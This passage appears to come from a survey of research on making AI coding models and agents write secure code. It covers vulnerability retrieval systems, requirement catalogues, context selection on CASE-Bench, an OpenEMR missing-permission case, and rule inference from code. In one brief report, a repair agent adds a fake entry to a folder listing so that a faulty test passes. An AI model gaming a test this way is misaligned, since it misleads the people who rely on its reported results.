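Other systems retrieve lessons from real vulnerabilities. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) starts from 704 vulnerabilities and their fixes. A language model condenses the cases for each type of weakness into a short guideline, and a program cuts each example from about 90 lines to about 17 that matter for the fix. For each request, the coding model writes a draft and describes what could make it vulnerable. RESCUE uses that description and the draft's library calls to find up to four likely types of weakness, then picks the closest example. The model writes the code again with the guideline and the example in its prompt.

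*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeGuarder, which splits a request into sub-tasks and looks up the causes and fixes of similar past vulnerabilities for each. It keeps the guidance for the five riskiest sub-tasks, weighting each kind of mistake by how often language models make it. Null-pointer errors have a weight of 0.40 because they made up 40% of the errors in an earlier study. The table of weights covers mostly memory and arithmetic errors, and any weakness not in it, such as SQL injection, path traversal or missing authorization, has a weight of 0.01. For a long request, CodeGuarder could therefore drop the guidance that `export_report` needs.

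*SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) organizes past cases by CWE's hierarchy of weaknesses, in which cross-site scripting and code injection, for example, are both kinds of injection. A planning agent predicts the likely weaknesses and writes a snippet of vulnerable code for each. SEEK then searches only the cases filed under those weaknesses and their subtypes. A second agent discards irrelevant results and can have the planner try again once. If nothing useful remains, the coding model gets the original request unchanged.

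On CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 94 coding scenarios, SEEK raised the share of Gemma 4 31B's code that was both functional and secure from 64.7% to 77.4%. Searching all the cases without using the tree raised it to 73.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on the tree.

Xu and colleagues compared BRACE with two of the retrieval systems on CWEval, a set of 119 small tasks in five languages with both functional and security tests. Six open models made ten attempts at each task. The table shows the share of tasks for which at least one attempt passed.

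| Added to the request | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.1% | 54.3% | 49.7% |
| General request for secure code | 80.8% | 66.4% | 61.9% |
| CodeGuarder | 76.6% | 64.7% | 58.1% |
| RESCUE | 78.4% | 70.5% | 64.7% |
| BRACE | 78.9% | 75.8% | 69.6% |

Specific guidance beat the general request in two of three cases, by smaller margins than on CyberNative. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RESCUE because its cases cover only Python, C and C++, while 42 of the tasks are in Go or JavaScript. On *BaxBench*, which tests complete backends, Gemma 4 31B wrote correct and secure programs for 33.8% of tasks with no guidance, 37.3% with the general request and 42.2% with BRACE.

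CodeGuarder also did poorly in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), which also tested it on CWEval, with four open models. The share of code that was secure rose from 54.2% to 59.6%, but the share that worked fell from 73.0% to 60.1%, which left the share that was both secure and working at about 52%. Lin and colleagues had reported that security rose from 60.8% to 73.1%, but their benchmark had no functional tests, so they could only check how closely the code resembled a reference solution.

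### New knowledge or a reminder?

These systems might work by teaching the model something new or by drawing its attention to something it already knows. Xu and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the unused knowledge "dormant". To test it, they changed one part of BRACE at a time and also had each model repair its own code. The results below are averages for the same four open models on CyberNative.

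| Guidance | Safe programs |
|---|---|
| General request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Random weaknesses, with descriptions and defences | 44.2% |
| The model audits its own draft and repairs it | 54.9% |
| Names of up to three predicted weaknesses | 88.0% |
| Predicted weaknesses, with descriptions and defences | 91.2% |

Naming the weaknesses was enough to produce almost the full effect. A label like "path traversal" does not explain how to prevent the weakness, so the model must have already known the defence. Naming random weaknesses helped much less, so the gain did not come simply from adding security vocabulary.

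However, the selector was Gemma 4 31B, which is larger than any of the four smaller models it advised, so a stronger model supplied the knowledge of which weakness mattered. The self-audit result also depends on security knowledge, because the smaller models had to find their own mistakes. The commercial models provide a cleaner test. GPT-5.6 Sol is presumably stronger on security than Gemma, yet Gemma's advice raised its average from 83.3% with the general request to 93.9%, most likely by reminding it of what it had already learned.

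More guidance can make results worse. BRACE worked best with three to five weaknesses, and with 100 the share of safe C++ programs fell below 40%. When Shi and Zhang gave models the raw vulnerability records instead of the condensed ones, two of the three models did worse than with no help. In one JavaScript task about turning stored data into objects, Al Mamun and Uddin's system retrieved advice about path traversal, and the number of working programs fell from 15 out of 20 to 4.

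This approach depends heavily on picking the right weakness, which is difficult because a request describes behaviour and rarely mentions an attack. For example, a request to store a value in a web header doesn't mention line breaks, which let an attacker add other headers. In 58% of tasks, Gemma's three guesses included the weakness that CWEval tests for. Al Mamun and Uddin have a model write a hypothetical vulnerable solution, then search the CWE list for records that resemble it. With a reranking step, their five results included the right weakness or a direct subtype in 89% of tasks, compared with 47% when they searched with the request itself.

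### Selecting requirements from a catalogue

A security requirement states what the code must do, whereas a CWE entry describes a mistake. Farinha wrote a security manual and compiled it into a catalogue that gives each requirement an identifier and the risk levels at which it applies. An organisation assigns each application one of three risk levels based on its exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the impact of an attack. The coding agent sends the task and the level to a server, which matches terms in the task to topics such as input validation and returns the relevant requirements but no code.

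Farinha first tested the catalogue on *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 307 short programming tasks, each with functional tests and security tests. A language model judges the security tests because a program's output may not show whether it handled the attack safely. In the paper's example, two programs return nothing when an attacker requests a forbidden file, but one tries to open the file first. In the paper's own tests, the best model passed both kinds of test on fewer than 15% of tasks.

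Farinha had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, attempt 59 of the Python tasks with and without the catalogue.

| DualGauge result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed all security tests | 44.1% | 78.0% |
| Individual security tests passed | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| Tasks that passed both | 20.3% | 30.5% |

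The security gains are too large to be explained by chance, since 23 tasks became secure and only three stopped being secure. The number of tasks that passed both kinds of test, which Farinha had chosen in advance as the main measure, rose from 12 to 18, but chance could explain that rise (p = 0.11). The rise also depends on a repair to the benchmark's software, which had misplaced a line and stopped 22 of the programs written with requirements from starting. Before the repair, only 11 of the programs written with requirements passed both kinds of test.

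The second experiment used 28 *BaxBench* scenarios, one Python framework and Claude Opus 4.5. The catalogue, which did not draw on knowledge of the tests, raised the share of working programs that withstood every exploit from 65% to 86%, about the same as the 85% with the oracle prompt.

The improvement looks smaller in counts than in percentages. Without requirements, 26 programs worked, and 17 of those were secure. With the catalogue, 21 worked, and 18 of those were secure. The catalogue cut the number of correct but exploitable programs from nine to three, but produced only one more program that was both correct and secure. The oracle prompt produced 23 correct and secure programs in total. When Claude Code wrote the programs, the number that were correct and secure fell slightly with the catalogue, from 16 to 15 in one framework and from 18 to 16 in another.

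Each experiment used one model and one attempt per task, and Farinha estimates that a *BaxBench* run of this size had only a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-point improvement. Farinha also built the catalogue, the selector and the server, and no outside expert has reviewed the catalogue's content. Farinha had already used 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks in trial runs to settle the agent's instructions.

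Neither experiment included a general security reminder, so it's unclear how much of the gain such a reminder alone would have produced. In *BaxBench*'s published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a general reminder produced most of the gain that the oracle prompt did.

### The Fibonacci bound

One DualGauge task asks for a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number, using a loop. The function must report an error for negative numbers, non-integers and "infinite-loop conditions". The server sent the agent 15 requirements and eight broader objectives about input validation, all as bare names and identifiers. The agent's code checked the type and sign of n and then, in simplified form, did this:

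```python
if n > 100_000:
    raise ValueError("Invalid input.")
```

The agent attributed the limit to an objective called "Controlled Failure And Non-Revealing Client Error Surface". That name doesn't mention limits, so the agent supplied both the idea of a limit and the number. This fits the view that a short cue can get a model to use knowledge it already has.

The limit matters because Fibonacci numbers grow exponentially. With φ ≈ 1.618,

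$$F_n \approx \frac{\varphi^n}{\sqrt{5}}, \qquad \text{so } F_n \text{ takes about } n \log_2 \varphi \approx 0.694\,n \text{ bits}$$

For n = 100,000, the answer takes up less than nine kilobytes. One of the security tests uses n = 10¹⁵, for which the answer alone would fill about 87 terabytes. The judge passed both the code with the limit, which rejected this input in 190 milliseconds, and the code written without requirements, which has no limit and ran until the benchmark stopped it after 60 seconds.

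Farinha uses this case to argue that benchmarks should also measure conformance, the share of applicable requirements that the code satisfies. If R is the set of requirements that apply to a task, then

$$\text{conformance}(p) = \frac{|\{r \in R : p \text{ satisfies } r\}|}{|R|}$$

Each requirement should also be traced to the code that implements it. This would help separate failures that an ordinary score combines: the model implemented a requirement badly, the catalogue lacked the requirement, or the test rejected code that met it. Tracing seems feasible, since 27 of the 28 *BaxBench* programs written with requirements cite requirement identifiers in the code. Farinha checked 202 of these citations and found the corresponding control in the same file for 95% of them, but did not establish that the controls worked.

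The measure covers only what is in R. If the catalogue contains no rule about rival customers, `export_report` can score 100% and still show one customer another's orders.

### When stricter code stops working

The limit of 100,000 would also prevent a mathematician from computing the 200,000th Fibonacci number. That may be an acceptable tradeoff on a public server, but it is a defect in a program that runs on the mathematician's own computer.

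In the main *BaxBench* experiment, six programs that had worked without requirements failed when requirements were included. Two had ordinary bugs, including a validator that rejected every valid expression. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret, one required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`, one rejected requests without a content type, and one rejected a login request containing a field that the specification doesn't declare.

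Farinha argues that many such failures come from flaws in the tests, which use values that the task never mentions, some of which break published standards. Farinha reran the agent-written programs with longer passwords and secrets and with valid card numbers. In one framework, 20 programs were then correct and secure with requirements and 17 without. In the other, there were 19 each. Farinha chose the new values after seeing the results, and the differences are still small enough to be due to chance.

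The argument is convincing for the password, since few real services should accept `pass1`. It is weaker for the undeclared field. The test logs in with the same data it used to register, including the user's name, and the stricter program rejected the login because of that extra field. The program written without requirements accepted it and still withstood every exploit. Rejecting unknown fields can be a sensible precaution, but here it locked out legitimate users with no measured gain in security.

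On DualGauge, 17 of the 23 tasks that became secure failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to security requirements that conflicted with the tests, four to details the tasks did not specify, four to the benchmark's software and two to faulty code. A published standard supports the code in only one of the seven conflicts. Farinha made all of these judgments alone.

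Sometimes the code is plainly at fault. One CWEval task about web headers describes a list of languages as valid input. Al Mamun and Uddin found that when a model was given the relevant CWE records, its code blocked the attack but accepted only a single language, so it rejected the valid list. In another task, a model's code rejected every absolute file path, although the task doesn't restrict where the folder can be.

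Al Mamun and Uddin try to prevent this with SecGent, a self-evaluation system. A testing agent first writes a functional test and a security test from the task and the retrieved weaknesses. A coding agent then writes the program without seeing the tests. If the program fails either test, the coding agent gets the error messages and can try to repair the program up to twice. SecGent keeps a repair only if the program now passes a test it failed before and still passes every test it passed before.

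Researchers compared SecGent with Claude Code on 48 tasks, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 in both. When they asked Claude Code for secure code as well as working code, the share of its code that was secure rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. With SecGent, 93.8% was secure and 93.3% worked.

Across all five models and the full benchmark, SecGent kept 291 repairs. Of these, 71 made a program both functional and secure when the original was not. In 66 of those 71 cases the original did not work, so these repairs mostly restored functionality. Eleven repairs ruined programs that had been fine, usually because SecGent's test was wrong. In one case, the test required a folder's listing to include the folder's name, so the agent added a fake entry to the output.

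### What a list of weaknesses leaves out

All of these methods have to assume something about the attacker, and most assume a stranger who can send any input. Patir and colleagues acknowledge this. Their tasks don't describe where the code will run, so each security test specifies an attack and the outcome it must not achieve. They chose attacks for which "there is no deployment in which the attack succeeding is acceptable". This makes the results clear-cut but excludes questions whose answers differ between projects, such as whether a caller may export another customer's orders.

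Suppose BRACE's selector reads a request for `export_report` and lists path traversal, SQL injection and authorization bypass. Naming the first two is enough for a capable model, because they have standard defences. Naming the third prompts the model to check whether the caller may see the record, but the model still doesn't know which callers the project allows. Shi and Zhang similarly found that RESCUE helped less with vulnerabilities that are specific to what a program does, which they attribute to less explicit constraints.

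Farinha's risk levels come closest to describing a particular project. Classifying projects by exposure and data would probably put the owner's command-line tool and the public service at different levels. But Farinha gave every task the middle level, so the experiments don't show whether the level improves the code. A level also doesn't specify who trusts whom. A report service for competing companies and one for unrelated households could get the same level and requirements, although only the first has to hide who its customers are.

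A team could add such rules to its own catalogue. The server would then deliver the rule about identical replies whenever a task involves customers' orders, and not when the agent is changing the colour of a button. That would keep the guidance short, which the experiments that named too many weaknesses suggest is important, but somebody would still have to know the rule and write it down.

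## Can a coding assistant find the trust boundaries in the existing code?

Sometimes a project's developers have already written the rule as code. Suppose another page of the report service compares `customer_id` with `session.customer_id` before it reads any orders. An agent that finds this comparison can see where the trust boundary is and add the same check to `export_report`. But if the agent finds an older page without the comparison, it may copy that page instead.

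Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, measured how much it matters which other code from a repository a model sees when it works on a task. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities from the CVE list, in 51 open-source projects and seven programming languages. They varied only this selection of code and kept the request and the tests the same.

### Filling a gap in a real project

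For each task, the researchers took the last version of a project before its developers fixed the vulnerability, and removed the code that the fix changed, a median of ten lines. The model gets the rest of the file with a placeholder in the gap, along with a description of what the missing code should do and who will use it. In most conditions it also gets some code from other files. The description doesn't mention any attack or defence, and the model can't see the project's change history.

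The benchmark software inserts the model's code, builds the project, runs functional tests and then runs an exploit that worked on the original code. There are four possible outcomes:

- unbuildable, if the project doesn't build or start
- incorrect, if a functional test fails
- correct but exploitable, if the functional tests pass and the exploit works
- secure, if the functional tests pass and the exploit has no effect.

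Code that rejects every request fails the functional tests, so it can't count as secure. A reviewer who had not seen the official fix wrote a secure version of each region to check that the tests accept more than one solution, and 143 of the 145 versions passed. The exploits don't cover every attack, though. Variants that the researchers wrote for 40 tasks broke 7.3% of the programs that had withstood the original exploits.

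Two experts also judged where a programmer could have learned the security property that the missing code needed. In 38 tasks, the request and the file with the missing code were enough to work it out. In 99, the programmer also needed other code in the repository, and in eight, even that was not enough. Someone who can read the whole repository and knows where to look could therefore work out the property in 94% of the tasks.

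That share is probably higher than it would be for security rules in general. Every task comes from a vulnerability that somebody found, published and fixed. The researchers left out vulnerabilities they could not reproduce and those whose fix changed more than ten files. A rule that exists only in a contract or in a developer's head is less likely to lead to a public CVE, because outsiders can't tell when the code breaks it. The experts also knew the fix when they marked the relevant code, whereas a model has to recognise that code without knowing the vulnerability.

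### More code, but not more security

The researchers compared 13 methods of choosing extra code, using six models and three attempts per task. Eleven methods are meant to help the model write working code, for example by finding similar code or the definitions of functions that the file uses. Each method could add at most 8,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the six models. Programs counted as "secure" also pass the functional tests.

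| Code the model saw | Works | Secure | Correct but exploitable | Secure (access-control tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File with the gap only | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% | 2.0% |
| Plus about 118,000 tokens of the repository | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% | not reported |
| Plus code that Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% | 2.9% |
| Plus a source-to-sink slice | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 9.3% |
| Plus the safeguards that experts marked | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% | 17.6% |

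In the second row, the researchers filled a 128,000-token prompt with as much of the repository as would fit, starting from the folder that contains the gap. More programs worked, but no more of them were secure. Only 6% of the projects fit entirely in the prompt, so the model usually saw just part of the repository.

Claude Code's selection gave the highest secure rate of the eleven methods that aim at working code, but none of the eleven differed from the file alone by more than chance could explain. Exploitable programs made up 72% of the gain from the method that produced the most working programs (65.1%). Yu and colleagues suggest that these methods search for code that does something similar to the missing code. If the missing code is a page that saves a form, such a search is more likely to find another page that saves a form without a permission check than the check itself in a central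 module.

The last row adds the safeguards that the experts had marked and the path that untrusted data takes through the program. No tool could produce this selection for a new task, because the experts used their knowledge of the fix. Adding this information nearly doubled the overall secure rate and raised the rate for access control about ninefold, but three-quarters of the attempts still did not produce secure code.

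Current models would probably get higher rates in every row. Yu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5, but they report no separate results for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. How much those models would gain from seeing the right safeguards is therefore unknown.

### Following untrusted data through the program

A source-to-sink slice is the part of a program that untrusted data passes through on its way to a sensitive operation. Yu and colleagues built slices with two existing code-analysis tools, CodeQL and Joern, in five steps:

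1. Find the untrusted values that reach the gap, and the sensitive operations that the program can reach with the gap's result.
2. Collect the paths between them, up to two function calls away, and the guards on those paths. A guard is a condition that decides whether the program gets as far as the sensitive operation.
3. In web applications, connect each page that receives a request to the forms that send it. Recognise guards by what they do, such as stopping early when a permission check fails, so that nobody has to list the project's own check functions.
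4. Put the shortest paths first, with each path's guards ahead of its other code, and stop at 8,000 tokens.
5. If there is no path, add nothing.

The average slice had about 4,100 tokens, far fewer than the second row of the table. Measured against the improvement from the experts' selection, the slices achieved

$$\frac{18.1 - 12.6}{24.8 - 12.6} \approx 0.45$$

or a little under half, without anyone marking the code by hand. The improvement over the file alone is too large to be explained by chance. The slices also did better than a generic security reminder, which reached 13.9%, but that difference could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

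Slices helped most on the 37 tasks that depended on a project-specific rule, where they raised the secure rate by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for Claude Code's selection. On tasks that need only a standard defence, slices raised it by 1.8 points and Claude Code's selection by 2.0. For memory safety, CodeGuarder, which supplies lessons from past vulnerabilities in other projects, did slightly better than slices. A tool could therefore choose its method by the kind of task, and look for project code mainly when the task depends on who is allowed to do what.

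An earlier experiment gave a less favourable result. In *RealSec-bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 105 Java tasks. The models often did worse when given functions from the data's path than when given functions chosen by a text search. The researchers think that focusing narrowly on the vulnerable path leaves out code the model needs to make the function work.

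The guards may explain part of the difference, because Wang and colleagues selected functions on the path of a known vulnerability, and such a path may not contain an adequate guard. When Yu and colleagues removed the guards from their slices, the gain fell from 6.0 points to 1.2. Wang and colleagues' comparison is also based on very few successes, since no model wrote working and secure code for more than 8% of the tasks. They judged security with static analysis and AI raters instead of exploits. In CASE-Bench, static analysis and exploits gave different results for 36.8% of the working programs and ranked the methods differently.

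A slice can only include code that the analysis can reach, so it would miss a check that runs in a gateway configured in another repository.

### Changing one piece of code at a time

Each method changes many things at once, so comparing the methods doesn't isolate the effect of a safeguard. Yu and colleagues therefore made one change at a time to the code that the experts had marked, using three of the models.

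| Change | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Remove a function that performs the operation safely | Secure −8.1 |
| Remove an input validator | Secure −6.7 |
| Remove the code that defines what is allowed | Secure −5.2 (−11.3 for access control) |
| Remove what a function requires of its callers | Secure −3.9 |
| Give the safeguard a neutral name | Secure −3.1 |
| Put the safeguard in the middle of 4,000 tokens | Secure −0.6 |
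| Put the safeguard in the middle of 64,000 tokens | Secure −5.9 |
| Add one insecure exemplar | Correct but exploitable +6.3 |
| Add irrelevant code of the same length instead | Correct but exploitable +0.6 |

Replacing a safeguard with irrelevant code of the same length caused nearly as large a loss as removing it, so the losses did not come from a shorter prompt. Part of the loss is in functionality, because a safe function also helps the model write working code. About four in ten of the programs that stopped being secure also stopped working.

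The insecure exemplars are real code from the same projects. When the researchers added an exemplar that lacked the safeguard, they kept the safeguard itself in the prompt, and the model still wrote exploitable code more often than before. By contrast, appending as much as 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the rate of exploitable programs by at most 0.9 points.

Insecure exemplars may also explain why longer prompts can lower the secure rate. With one method that searches for similar code, the secure rate rose from 13.5% to 16.6% as the prompt limit grew to 8,000 tokens, then fell to 14.6% at 32,000. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the share of prompts containing an insecure exemplar rose from 41% to 90%.

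Neutral names did more harm in web applications (4.6 points) than in memory-safety tasks (1.2 points), probably because models recognise a permission check partly by a name like `check_permission`. A team that calls its ownership check `validate2` could make the check easier to find by renaming it.

The researchers also labelled what went wrong in each program that was correct but exploitable. The figures below are per 100 attempts, and a program can have more than one label. The first column covers the eleven methods that aim at working code, and the second covers slices and CodeGuarder.

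| Label | Meaning | Methods for working code | Slices and CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The prompt lacked a safeguard that the task needed | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| Imitated | The program closely resembles an insecure exemplar in the prompt | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Knowledge | The program lacks a standard defence that needs no project code | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Unused | The prompt had the safeguard, but the program doesn't use it | 6.7 | 11.9 |
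| Misused | The program uses the safeguard but can still be attacked | 4.0 | 9.4 |

"Missing" is close to a specification failure, while "knowledge" and "misused" look more like capability failures. "Unused" is harder to classify, because a model given a check among thousands of tokens of code may not infer that the new function needs it too. The methods that supplied more security information reduced "missing" failures but left more programs in which the model did not use a safeguard or misapplied it. A plain instruction such as "call this check before saving" might help with "unused" failures, but the experiment did not include one.

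### What agents look for

Yu and colleagues also ran three coding agents on the same tasks: SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-agent with GPT-5.4, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents could search and run the whole project but could edit only the gap.

The coding agents read between 127,000 and 204,000 tokens of code per run, but they saw the relevant safeguard in only 27–36% of runs, depending on the agent. On the 74 tasks whose repositories contain an insecure example, they saw one in 43–51% of runs. In 99 of the 145 tasks, the security property depends on other code in the repository, though not every task requires the agent to see a safeguard elsewhere.

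The agents' searches help explain what they missed. Of their queries, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. Only 13% seemed to the researchers to have a security purpose, whatever their wording.

All this reading increased the number of working programs but barely increased the number of secure ones. The agents' secure rates were between 16.1% and 18.4%. The same models did about as well with a single prompt and at most 8,000 tokens of selected code, at less than a tenth of the cost.

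| What happened in the run | Secure |
|---|---|
| The agent never saw the safeguard | 12.7% |
| It saw the safeguard but did not use it | 15.8% |
| It saw the safeguard and used it | 34.5% |

In 41% of the runs where an agent saw a safeguard, the agent did not use it. The table doesn't prove that seeing a safeguard makes the code secure, since safeguards may be easier to find in easier tasks. But the agent usually saw the safeguard before its first edit, and the experiments that removed safeguards from the prompt also suggest that seeing one helps.

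Wu and colleagues likewise found that taking more steps did not lead agents to write safer code. Claude Fable 5 used the fewest steps per task and had the highest secure rate, while three other models took about twice as many steps and did worse.

Yu and colleagues suggest that an agent search for the safeguards around a sensitive operation before editing the code, and check after editing that those safeguards protect the untrusted value. They did not test either step.

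### A permission rule in OpenEMR

OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, has a page where staff can add or change an amendment to a patient's record. The page did not check for the required permission, so anyone with a login could change the amendments. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-2732* (2022), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as missing authorization in versions before 7.0.0.1 and rates its severity at 8.3 out of 10.

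In the CASE-Bench task, the model has to write the part of the page where the permission check belongs. The rule appears in a different file, `demographics.php`, where it controls access to a panel on the patient's page. The file the model has to complete contains a check for another permission, but that check only affects how the form looks.

```php
// demographics.php: the permission for amendments
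'auth' => AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment', '', 'write')

// add_edit_amendments.php, below the gap: a different permission
$haveAccess = AclMain::aclCheckCore('patients', 'trans');
```

Two closely related pages, which list and print amendments, have no permission check. A model that imitates them omits the check too. If it instead imitates the nearest check in the file it is editing, its code checks for the wrong permission.

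Each method had 18 attempts, three with each of the six models. None of the programs was secure when the model was given only the file that contains the gap. CodeGuarder's advice about authorization led to one secure program. Some of the others checked only that the user had logged in, which the attacker had done, and some required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician in the functional tests. Both checks are reasonable guesses for someone who knows that the page needs a check but not which one.

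With Claude Code's selection, which included `demographics.php` but placed it after the unprotected pages, three programs were secure. With the slice, which traced the request from the form to the database and so included the right check, six were secure. With the experts' selection, 12 were secure. Four of the other six checked the right permission, but only after the page had processed the request.

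Yu and colleagues chose this task because the methods differed more on it than on any other access-control task, so the typical difference is smaller. Still, it shows how much a model has to infer even when the rule is in the repository. The model must find a condition on a panel and infer that it also applies to a form on another page. A threat model could state the rule directly: "Only users with the amendment permission may change amendments."

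### Agents copy secure code as well as insecure code

In CASE-Bench, the agents chose what to read, so the runs in which they saw insecure code may have differed in other ways. Sun and colleagues controlled for this by giving agents the same task in two versions of a repository, one with secure code near the task and one with insecure code.

In the first experiment, agents built 96 web backends in repositories that already contained up to five finished applications. The new application did not depend on the existing ones, and the request did not mention them. Compared with an empty repository, insecure existing applications reduced the share of programs that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most from secure existing applications, at 9.0 points.

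The agents seem to have copied particular patterns from the neighbouring code, not its general level of care. The security of that code made little consistent difference to what the agents wrote when its only weaknesses were ones that could not occur in the new application, even though the agents had instructions to follow the existing style.

The 35.4-point gap mentioned earlier comes from the second experiment, which used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. In one task from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, GPT-5.6 Sol read another file with similar logic before writing the missing code. It included a check that an index stayed within bounds when that file had one, and omitted it otherwise. Across all the pairs, the model's secure rate was 91% when the surrounding code was secure and 42% when it was insecure.

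The gap would be smaller for an average task, because the researchers picked places where the project had similar code elsewhere (253 of the 804 candidates they searched) and rewrote that code to create the contrast. The model's code in these tasks also had to build but did not have to pass functional tests.

However, the effect also appears in newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were among the models tested on the C and C++ tasks, and every model tested had a gap of at least 25 points. The researchers have not tested Claude Fable 5 or any model newer than GPT-6 Astra.

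A warning to be careful with existing code had mixed effects. In the C and C++ projects, it narrowed the gap for every model. In the backend tasks, it reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code compared with an instruction to follow that code's style, but it also reduced the benefit from secure neighbouring code. The agents relied less on existing code in general instead of distinguishing secure code from insecure code. A warning that names the unsafe file, like the "DO NOT COPY" entry in the threat model for the export service, might avoid this problem, but Sun and colleagues did not test one.

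Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the code around a gap can also lead a model to repeat the original mistake. Their agents wrote working code less often when they had to rebuild a large part of a project than when they filled in single functions, but the share that was both functional and secure stayed level or rose, reaching nearly a third for GPT-5.6-Sol. This is possibly because an agent with more to write designs the data flow and the checks itself, whereas the code around a small gap still fits the vulnerable code that was removed.

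Developers may not know which code an assistant has read. Some editors now predict a programmer's next edit and insert it when the programmer presses Tab. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that such editors can send the model recently viewed files, code from elsewhere in the project and the programmer's recent edits, including those since undone. A programmer who deletes an unsafe database query after noticing the problem may therefore see the same pattern in a later suggestion. Of the developers surveyed for the paper, 81.1% had noticed security problems in these suggestions, but only 12.3% explicitly checked the suggested code for security.

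Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents to review the vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written. The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so they could usually recognise a flaw that they had not avoided while writing. When the researchers instead asked why the agents had written the code that way, the agents answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

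The five models rarely mentioned the vulnerability without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three never did. A developer can get more of these warnings by asking for a review as a separate step. If someone knows the old code is vulnerable, fixing it before giving an agent new work would also remove the bad example.

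## Can unwritten security rules be inferred from code and project records?

When an agent works out a security rule while writing a function, it usually applies the rule only in that function. In the OpenEMR example, the agent had to work out again on every attempt, from a panel on another page, that changing an amendment requires the amendment permission. A tool could instead infer such rules in advance and write them down, so that a maintainer can correct them and later tasks can start from them. Researchers were inferring rules from code long before they had language models, mostly to find bugs.

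### Rules that most of the code follows

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in Linux and OpenBSD without knowing in advance which rules the code had to follow. They treated each action in the code as a sign of what its programmer believed.

Some unwritten security rules can be inferred from code with little doubt. A kernel must not directly read memory through a pointer that a user's program supplies, because the user could have set it to any address. A programmer who passes a pointer to one of the kernel's special copying routines must believe that it comes from a user, while one who reads through it directly must believe that it is safe. If code does both with the same pointer, one of the two is wrong. With this check, the researchers found 35 security holes and had 19 false alarms. They also compared functions that do the same job. In Linux,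 55 "write" routines treated their second argument as untrusted, and the two that read it directly were both bugs.

Other signs are weaker. If a permission check comes before a sensitive operation, the programmer may have meant it to protect that operation, or the order may be a coincidence. For such cases, Engler and colleagues count. Suppose the operation occurs in n places and the check comes first in e of them. Then

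$$z = \frac{e/n - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

is the number of standard errors by which the observed rate exceeds an expected rate p₀, which they usually set to 0.9. If 19 of 20 request handlers call the check, z is 0.05/0.067, or about 0.75. If 99 of 100 do, z is 0.09/0.03 = 3.0, so the one remaining handler is a much stronger suspect. The researchers rank the suspected errors by z and inspect them from the top until there are too many false alarms.

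The statistic works well for an operating system with thousands of similar calls but poorly for a small web service. When exactly one handler lacks the check,

$$z = \frac{(0.1 - 1/n)\sqrt{n}}{0.3}$$

which is zero for ten handlers and negative for fewer. A service in which nine of ten pages check who owns an order would therefore give the tenth page a score of zero. Counting also can't reveal a rule that nobody follows. None of OpenEMR's three amendment pages enforced the amendment permission, so a count of those pages would have suggested that no such rule existed.

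### Where untrusted data enters

Tools that trace data from sources to sinks need lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers, which are functions that make untrusted data safe, for example by escaping special characters. Omitting a source or sink from these lists leads to missed vulnerabilities, and omitting a sanitizer leads to false alarms.

*Merlin*, a 2009 system by Livshits, Nori and colleagues, infers sources, sinks and sanitizers from the way data moves through a program. The researchers assumed that most paths from a source to a sink pass through a sanitizer, and that a program has few sanitizers. Suppose two functions read outside data, each passes it through a different helper, and both paths then go through a function called `Cleanse` before the program writes the data out. Either both helpers are sanitizers or only `Cleanse` is, and the second explanation requires fewer sanitizers.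 Merlin weighs such explanations across the whole program, using probabilities because some of the constraints conflict. On ten large business applications, it produced 167 new labels that the researchers confirmed. With these labels, an existing analyser found 322 more vulnerabilities and raised 13 fewer false alarms.

Merlin treats a function as a possible sanitizer only if it takes text and returns text. An ownership check usually returns yes or no, or stops the request, so Merlin could not label it a safeguard. The method suits injection attacks, where the danger is in the data, but not rules about who may see what.

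Li, Dutta and Naik (2024), in *IRIS*, describe a later system, Seldon (2019), which turned the same task into a linear optimization problem so that it could handle more code. Both systems have to analyse the code of the libraries that a program uses. IRIS asks a language model instead, on the theory that the model has seen many uses of common libraries in training. For a chosen type of weakness, it works in four steps:

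1. Extract the library functions that the project calls and the parameters of the project's own public functions.
2. Have the model label each as a source, a sink or neither.
3. Give the labels to CodeQL, which traces the paths between them.
4. Have the model look at the code around each path and discard likely false alarms.

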